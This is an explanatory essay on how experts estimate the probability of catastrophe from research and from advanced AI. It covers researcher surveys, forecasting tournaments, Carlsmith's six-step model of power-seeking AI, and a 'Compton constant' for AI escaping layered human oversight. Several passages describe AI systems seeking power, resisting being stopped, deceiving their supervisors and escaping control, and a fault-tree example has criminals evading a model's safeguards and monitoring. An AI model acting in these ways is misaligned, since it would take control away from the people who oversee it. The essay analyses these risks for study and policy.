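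The policy bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it evade immunity and recreating an extinct one. An independent board must review any experiment that might produce one of them before it begins. Researchers must certify in writing whether their work falls under the rules, and they can lose federal funding for up to five years if they make a false statement. The ban does not cover privately funded work, and extending it to that work would require new legislation.

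The policy sets no numerical risk threshold. An experiment has the "potential" for a banned outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they consider it possible yet highly unlikely. The definition covers what the experiment might create, but not the chance that the product would then infect a worker and escape. Fouchier and his critics had disagreed about that chance by a factor of 40 million, and the government avoided their dispute by restricting the hazard itself.

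The rule can therefore be applied without good accident data, but it can also cover work with little chance of causing a catastrophe. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would remain on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy might be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believed it was meant to frighten researchers away from infectious disease work altogether.

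### Mirror life and a burden of proof without a number

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Living things use almost entirely one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins, and a mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune systems and natural predators that control ordinary bacteria. They argued that nobody should create mirror life unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe.

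Scientists have not made a mirror organism, and Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that they might be able to in ten to 30 years. Without any infections or laboratory-years to count, nobody can calculate an accident rate. The influenza record offers little help because it shows how people make mistakes, but not how ecosystems would respond to an organism unlike anything in nature.

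The scientists gave no probability of disaster and did not say what probability would be acceptable. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to build a mirror organism. That burden is easier to justify here than for influenza research, because few people would lose a working research programme and scientists can study individual mirror molecules, which may lead to new medicines, without building a whole organism. Experiments on how immune systems and enzymes handle those molecules could also supply some of the missing evidence. But the scientists did not define "compelling" evidence, so researchers who disagree about the danger can also disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient.

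The warning has been influential. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the synthetic biologist John Glass said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea. Ireland adds that preventing it is proving difficult. The US government, a major funder of biological research, included the creation of mirror organisms among the outcomes it banned in July 2026. Its rule is stricter than the scientists' recommendation because it makes no exception for compelling evidence of safety, although the government must review the policy at least every four years. The rule is also narrower because it applies only to federal funding. 虎嗅网 reports that no government has passed a law against such research and that scientists remain divided over whether a ban is premature.

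## Expert estimates of AI catastrophe and whether they mean anything

Advanced AI, like mirror life, has no accident record from which to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers have therefore turned to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting probability judgements from specialists or forecasters. Most of the groups questioned so far have put the probability that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity between about one in a thousand and one in two, though one group gave far lower figures when researchers asked the question in a different form. All these figures are point estimates, not upper bounds.

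### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. The team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and offered most of them $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

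Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

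The second question covers only one of the ways AI advances could lead to this outcome, so its probability cannot be higher than the first's. Yet its median answer was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a mechanism may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

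Wording mattered even more for dates. Researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap and treat such effects as evidence that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide.

The headline figure also depends on the choice of average. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. The survey's answers were similarly skewed by a minority of very high figures. The median describes the typical researcher's answer and is little affected by a few careless ones. But someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because even a small chance that the most worried people are right adds a lot to the total risk.

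Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median estimate of 5%. Fear of extinction probably did not lead people with so little interest in the subject to take part. Grace acknowledges that the researchers' predictions are unreliable and that some respondents may have been thinking of disasters other than literal extinction.

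These respondents are experts in building AI, which is different from being experts in how it might cause a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.)

Other samples give very different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to nearly the same question before the event, ten times the researchers' figure. These people had chosen to attend an event about the danger, and the organisers had added a condition about "unimpeded" development to the question.

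A University College London survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). But a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry more about something likelier. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The London survey also had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts.

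*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers 241 language models gave to the AI Impacts question. The models learned from human writing, which includes much argument about this risk, so their answers are not independent evidence about it.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used a more demanding method. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 169 people for what Hadshar describes as a four-stage process of deliberation. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Participants explained their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Because no one could collect a prize for correctly predicting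 extinction, the institute offered money for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The way the experts and superforecasters were recruited may be one reason. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people are concerned about extinction. A reader commenting on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts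 who stayed may have been unusually open to strange possibilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk and asked them to work out why. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

A survey of college graduates connected with the tournament produced an even larger gap. Some respondents first saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people who received the usual question. The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it does not show which mattered.

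Grace doubts that this undermines her survey. She argues that a researcher who meant 0.0001% but wanted to write a whole number would put 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave figures well above 5%. This is a good answer if people have a number in mind before they see the question, but if they make one up on the spot, the question may influence the number they choose. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with AI researchers, who should be harder to influence than the public.

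### The 2026 panels

FRI now questions a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, along with members of the public, in regular waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the wave of May and June 2026. It asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. The experts answered separately for two possible speeds of progress:

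| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI equals or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are medians, and each row assumes a speed of progress, so neither is an overall forecast. If slow and rapid progress were equally likely and were the only possibilities, the risk by 2100 would be about 6%. Separating the scenarios shows that a large part of any overall estimate depends on how capable the forecaster expects AI to become.

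The severity of the event matters at least as much. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. A reader told only that AI experts expect a "major harm event" might think they are forecasting something close to extinction.

Even the organisers can misdescribe the answer to a complicated question. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the article that launched the panel, the institute corrected its report of a result from a question framed as a prediction of other people's judgements.

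*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses an even broader definition of catastrophe. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

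The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations took no additional measures against AI risks. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. With "pragmatic" measures, both estimates fell to 12%, and none of the 24 was below 5%.

This study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. A $100 billion loss is far from extinction. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, though only some of those losses would involve AI. By contrast, the 2022 tournament's definition required about 800 million deaths, and its estimates of the chance that AI would cause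 such a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

The answer format may also have raised the figures. An expert with no idea how bad the harm would be might have spread the points evenly, putting 20% on catastrophe, which is close to the highest average in the study. We do not know how many experts did this, and the averages do not distinguish their answers from considered estimates of 20%.

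The 24 figures also can't be combined into a total risk. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, but Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and they never asked participants about the total. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than other experts, and that participants rated only the risks they specialised in, which they may find especially alarming.

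The table puts the main results together.

| Who answered | Event | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience | Almost the same | No date | Median about 50% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
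| FRI's expert panel, 2026 | Death of more than 10% of people | 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Delphi panel, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or comparable harm | 2030 | Mean up to 21.5% for a single risk |

People often quote these figures as if they were answers to the same question. The Delphi study itself reports that the tournament's forecasters gave AI "roughly a 3% chance" of causing extinction, but that was the experts' figure, which was eight times the superforecasters'.

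### Evan Hubinger's estimate

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to the subject rose sharply. That month Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The Center for AI Safety reported the estimate in its newsletter and added that Hubinger considered current models low-risk.

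The two judgements are consistent because Hubinger's estimate mostly concerns systems that do not exist yet. But it is far above the panel figures. Even assuming rapid progress, FRI's median expert gives a 5% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave at least a 10% chance that everyone would die, in less than half the time.

Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" is a lower bound, whereas physicists published upper bounds for colliders. Hubinger's job offers a close view of systems that outsiders cannot examine, which is a reason to take the estimate seriously. But people who fear AI are more likely to choose such a job, so one employee's view is weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The estimate is only as good as the reasoning behind it, and critics have argued since before 2026 that no reasoning available today can support such a number.

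### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument at length in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They write that nobody would take them seriously if they announced, without evidence, an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. They think people forget the need for evidence when the subject is AI, because a number looks as though it came from a method. In their view, a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and none of them works for AI existential risk.

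A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, called a reference class, as an insurer does with car accidents. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

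Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. This works for asteroids because scientists can combine the record of small impacts with well-tested physics. No comparable theory describes technological progress or how governments will respond to it. Some researchers have tried to estimate when AI will match humans by comparing computers with the brain, but these estimates require much shakier assumptions and do not address loss of control.

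Forecasters are left with their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament participants' written explanations and found the same kind of speculation that other people engage in. The AI experts' high estimates were at least 100 times the superforecasters' low estimates, although both groups had spent months on the subject.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions cannot show that the forecaster is right about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of everything they forecast. F always reports it. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance, and so overstates some risks by a factor of 10,000 or more.

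Forecasting competitions often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), or a logarithmic score based on the probability given to whatever happened. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters, F and G, where G is worse because it misjudges events with a true probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly, only one question in a hundred falls in that range, and G's error on each is tiny. They calculate that showing with 95% confidence that F is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

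Those numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions obscure the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, the logarithmic score would need only about 100,000 questions. If all the questions concerned events with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. It is therefore possible to detect a forecaster who assigns 1% to every improbable event. But by the 3/n rule, showing that a type of event happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases in which it doesn't happen. Even a perfect record on rare political or financial events would not prove that the same skill applies to superintelligent AI.

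Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. In some circles a high P(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Logarithmic scoring also pushes estimates up, since a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. A forecaster torn between 0.01% and 5% does better by reporting a figure near the middle of that range than one near the bottom.

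They conclude that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using the results. They oppose restrictions on AI development, saying these would probably increase the risk, and favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

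### What the replies establish

Forecasters who defend stated probabilities say that the alternative is vague language. "Negligible" also expresses a probability, but nobody can tell whether it means one in a hundred or one in a billion. Numbers don't remove all the confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as optimistic because her P(doom) was only 15%, although giving a number did make the misunderstanding visible.

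A numerical estimate also lets people check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the national power grid for a day, and the second thinks there is an 80% chance. If the attack happens, the laws of probability allow the first estimate to rise at most a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, and the second to rise only to 12.5%. Anyone whose estimate rises further had inconsistent beliefs before the attack. This check can expose bad reasoning, but consistent beliefs may still be wrong.

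Defenders add that governments already have to judge how likely some events are without a good reference class, such as a war escalating to nuclear weapons. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021 and reached 70% on 11 February 2022, less than two weeks before the invasion, while commentators were still making confident predictions in both directions. This shows that a crowd can respond sensibly to evidence about an unusual event. However, those forecasters could watch troops gather at the border and learned within weeks whether they were right, whereas nobody forecasting extinction has that kind of feedback.

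Grace makes a more modest case for surveys. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys proved them wrong. She also points out that every policy, including doing nothing, relies on a guess about the future. She would treat the 5% figure as a reason to investigate the danger carefully, not as a reliable forecast. This is a sensible use of a survey because it only requires respondents to be sincere and reasonably well informed.

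The strongest reply comes from a reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can justify 10%, nobody can justify 0.001% either, or be confident that restricting AI would increase the risk. The reader accepts that policies should be worthwhile if the risk is negligible, but asks why they should not also be worthwhile if it is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a partial answer in a footnote. They place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom, so they see no need to examine whether estimates are too low. This is a political principle, and someone who thinks the burden belongs on companies that expose the public to danger will reject it. Either way, deciding who has to make the argument does not lower the probability of catastrophe.

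The comparison with aliens also assumes a low starting probability. Most people have good reasons to think an alien landing in the next decade is very unlikely, so an unsupported claim of 80% doesn't change their minds. For AI, informed people disagree about the starting probability. Discarding every published estimate would not settle that disagreement or show that the risk is small.

A second reader pointed out that any estimate, high or low, is ambiguous unless the forecaster says whether it includes people's efforts to prevent the catastrophe. The probability that a large asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, depends partly on whether people try to deflect it. Forecasters rarely specify this for AI. A 5% estimate could mean that the danger is small and people can relax, or that it is enormous but people will probably deal with it in time if they keep working. The Delphi study tried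 to separate these possibilities by asking experts about a world with extra precautions and one without. But it described the precautions so briefly that, as the study acknowledges, different experts may have imagined different ones.

### The record on AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions to come due. AI had advanced much faster than most participants expected. In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening so soon, and the specialists 8.6%.

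| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, and both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did. Their similar accuracy weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the superforecasters' estimates deserve more trust than the AI experts', but it doesn't support the experts' higher estimates either. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple extension of the existing trend, though combining their forecasts helped.

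In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored a more recent set of AI forecasts, covering 18 months, and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd himself, though more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but models had reached 94% by September.

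Superforecasters have since changed their expectations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median.

Forecasters who were right about AI progress are not necessarily right about extinction. Among the tournament's participants, FRI found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter did not consistently give higher or lower estimates than the rest.

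The probability that AI causes extinction by taking control is the probability that somebody builds a sufficiently capable system, multiplied by the probability that such a system, once built, causes extinction this way. Test scores and company revenues provide evidence about the first probability. If recent results lead a forecaster to raise it from 20% to 80%, the estimated risk becomes four times as high. But if the second probability could be anything from 0.01% to 50%, the risk could still be anything from 0.008% to 40%.

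Most of the disagreement seems to be about the second probability. In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to 45 shorter-term questions, even though their extinction estimates were far apart. Two people can agree on how AI will score on tests next year and still disagree about whether a superhuman AI would seek power, whether people would notice in time, and whether they could stop it.

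The record still matters for anyone who thought the risk was low because progress would be slow. That reason is much weaker now, and the FRI panel's estimate of the risk by 2100 is about five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Sceptics who gave a low estimate because they thought people could control a capable AI have much less reason to change it.

Some questions with nearer deadlines may provide evidence about the harm itself. Forecasts from FRI's experts and superforecasters imply about a one-in-six chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031, and about a one-in-three chance by 2035. Those figures combine their 62% and 70% estimates for such an event by 2050 with the dates they expect if one happens. Such an event would test forecasts about accidents, attacks and the response to them, but a system that nobody could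 stop might behave quite differently from one that caused a limited disaster.

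## Models that calculate the risk from AI step by step

Two forecasters can agree about next year's AI systems and still differ a hundredfold about extinction, and a single figure from each does not show where they part ways. A step-by-step model can. It splits the catastrophe into events that must all happen, asks for a probability at each step, and multiplies:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

If there is a 50% chance that somebody builds a dangerous system, and a 20% chance that such a system escapes control once it exists, the chance of both is 10%. Each probability in the chain is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. The 20% therefore has to apply to a world in which somebody built the system, and developers in that world may be less careful than average.

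### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. Power helps with almost any goal, so such a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek power and to resist anyone who tried to stop it.

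Carlsmith estimated the chance that this would end in catastrophe by 2070.

| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
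| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it "highly-unstable" and subjective. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The table is more useful than the total because readers can replace the entries they disagree with. AI has advanced much faster since 2021 than most forecasters expected. Someone who now treats the first two steps as certain and keeps the other four figures gets 9.9%. Someone who thinks people would almost always regain control in time might change only the fifth figure, to 5%, and get 0.6%. Comparing their entries shows that these two readers disagree about the first, second and fifth steps.

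### What uncertainty does to the product

Few people can honestly give one exact probability for each step. If half of experts said 90% for each of the six steps in such a chain and half said 30%, the average for each step would be 60%, and multiplying the six averages would give 4.7%.

Now pick one expert's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat many times. The results vary enormously:

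| Low answers among the six | How often this happens | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 53% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 18% |
| 2 | 23% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 31% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 23% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.07% |

About two-thirds of the draws give a risk of 2% or less, although the average is 4.7%. Low answers lower the product more than high ones can raise it. If one step has a probability of 10%, the probability of the whole chain cannot exceed 10%, however likely the other steps are.

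For a decision that somebody has to make now, the right figure is the average, 4.7%, rather than the middle result of about 2%. If a coin toss decides whether a technology carries a 10% risk or none, the risk before the toss is 5%, and the same reasoning applies here. The spread of results still matters for research. It suggests that the danger is probably small, with some chance that it is very large, so finding out which is true would be very useful.

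The random draws also assume that the answers to different steps are independent, which is hard to believe. Someone who thinks safe systems are very hard to build will probably also expect more systems to seek power and fewer attempts at correction to succeed. In the extreme case, one half of the experts is right about every step, and the risk is either 53% or 0.07%. The average is then 27%, nearly six times higher, even though no expert has changed any answers. A careful forecaster can allow for such links when estimating each conditional probability, but mixing answers from different people loses them.

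A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. If Carlsmith's route has a 5% chance and three other independent routes have a 2% chance each, the risk of at least one catastrophe is 10.6%. Carlsmith therefore treated his estimates as lower bounds, and he warned that arguments with many steps can bias the answer. People hesitate to write 99% even for something nearly certain, so each extra step tends to make the product too low. Ten steps at 90% come to only 35%. A model that lists many separate routes tends to make the total too high, because small exaggerations on each route add up.

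### The Compton constant

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), Max Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) applied the same multiplication to the supervision of AI. Tegmark had earlier worked with Bostrom on bounds for collider disasters. The paper proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that a superintelligent AI will escape human control, after Arthur Compton's supposed limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. The paper gives that limit as 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the figure in Pearl Buck's article.

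One proposed plan is for people to use a weaker AI that they trust to supervise a stronger one. If that works, the stronger AI supervises a still stronger one, and so on up to superintelligence. The plan works only if every stage succeeds. With five stages and a 90% chance of success at each, the plan works 59% of the time, and the Compton constant is 41%.

News coverage in 2025 reported a value of about 90%. The paper's own discussion of the constant assigns it no value. It cites widely different opinions, from Yann LeCun's negligible probability to the 10–20% of Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. A figure of 90% needs several assumptions:

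- Simplified experiments, in which weaker models supervise stronger ones, are a good guide to real supervision.
- Models that researchers have instructed to deceive behave like models that deceive for reasons of their own.
- Success or failure at one stage does not affect the next.
- A single score captures how capable each model is.
- Nothing else prevents a loss of control if this form of supervision fails.

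Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and write that tests in more realistic settings should come next. The calculated failure rate would serve as an estimate of the constant only after such tests. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the MIT work as the outline of a research programme and notes that experts disagree on how likely loss of control is. The 90% figure also applies only if somebody builds superintelligence and relies on this plan, so it is not a forecast that humanity has a 90% chance of losing control.

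The paper's analysis of repeated risk is more durable because it holds for any value of the constant. The risk builds up each time society takes this gamble, as it does over a series of experiments. With a constant of 1%, the chance of keeping control falls to one half after 69 gambles. That takes 69 years if a new system requires the gamble every year, but less than six years if one requires it every month. With a constant of 10%, the chance falls to one half in fewer than seven gambles. Taking the gamble less often can therefore help as much as making each attempt safer.

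### Borrowing from nuclear engineering

Engineers have used more elaborate versions of these chains for half a century, in an approach called probabilistic risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex system.

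A fault tree begins with the accident and works backwards to its causes. For an AI company, the accident might be that a criminal gets hacking help from a restricted model. This could happen if the criminal tricks the model's safeguards and the company's monitoring misses it, or if the criminal steals the model, which avoids the monitoring. If the trick has a 10% chance of working and the monitoring has a 20% chance of missing it (both figures are made up), the first route has a probability of 2%. If theft has a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or about 3%. An event tree works forwards from an event such as the theft and branches each time a safeguard works or fails, with a probability on every branch.

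Both methods need a fairly complete list of ways to fail. Reactor designers can work through a list of parts such as pumps and valves, but nobody has such a list for what a language model might do, and its mistakes can look like correct answers. An adaptation by Wisakanto and colleagues, summarised by Jackson and colleagues, replaces the parts list with four headings: the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of society it could affect. Assessors then trace hazard pathways from a feature of the system forward to a harm, and from a harm back to the features that would make it possible. They consider what the system might do too well as well as what it might do badly. Because there is no failure history for calculating an exact probability, they give each pathway a risk band and record their assumptions.

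Another approach models marginal risk by starting from the current rate of a crime and estimating how much AI adds to it. Murray, Barrett and their co-workers have developed it for cyberattacks. They ask how much AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack. These effects multiply, so if AI raised all four by 50%, expected damage would be about five times as high, and a model that included only success rates would miss most of that increase.

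### A Bayesian network for phishing

Some of the same researchers had published a more flexible method in January. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities and the influences between them. Each quantity is a node with several possible states. An arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second node's states depend on the state of the first.

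The paper's example is phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. It sketches a small network in which the AI's command of language and the quality of email filtering both affect whether an employee opens a malicious email. The paper doesn't calculate a result from this network, but it cites an experiment that provides some of the inputs. People clicked on 54% of highly targeted messages from an automated AI tool, about the same as for messages by human experts, and on 12% of conventional ones. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

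A simplified network can combine those results with two guesses:

- AI writes 20% of phishing emails (a guess).
- Employees click on 54% of the AI-written emails that reach them and 12% of the others.
- Half of companies use an AI filter that misses 2.75% of phishing emails. The rest use an older filter that misses 50% (a guess).

The chance that a phishing email gets through is (0.5 × 2.75%) + (0.5 × 50%), or 26.4%. The chance that an employee then clicks on it is (0.2 × 54%) + (0.8 × 12%), or 20.4%. Multiplying the two gives a 5.4% chance that the email succeeds.

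New evidence changes the probabilities throughout the network. If investigators find that AI now writes 80% of phishing emails, the success rate rises to 12%. If every company then installs the AI filter, the rate drops to 1.3%, well below the original rate. Analysts can also work backwards from an effect to its causes. With the original figures, learning that an employee has clicked raises the probability that AI wrote the email from 20% to 53%, and the probability that the company had the older filter from 50% to 95%.

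So far the example treats writing and filtering as unrelated. Suppose instead that AI-written emails get past the older filter 80% of the time. An arrow from the writing node to the filtering node can represent this dependence, and the original 5.4% rises to 7.0%. Representing dependence is the main advantage over a simple chain, where an analyst can easily multiply dependent probabilities as if they were independent.

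However, each arrow from a yes-or-no influence doubles the number of combinations for which a node needs probabilities. A node with ten such influences needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and experts would have to guess most of them. A standard network also cannot contain loops, although an attacker can rewrite an email repeatedly until it gets through. Jackson and colleagues concede that no standard method exists for turning the results of AI tests into probabilities, and that security companies' reports may exaggerate the threats that help them sell products. Many steps also separate a click from a catastrophe, so a model of a national power failure would need many more nodes, with much less data for the later ones.

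### Scenarios for insurers

A network or a tree can include only events that somebody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. They want to imagine as many of the third kind as possible, and then estimate the risk.

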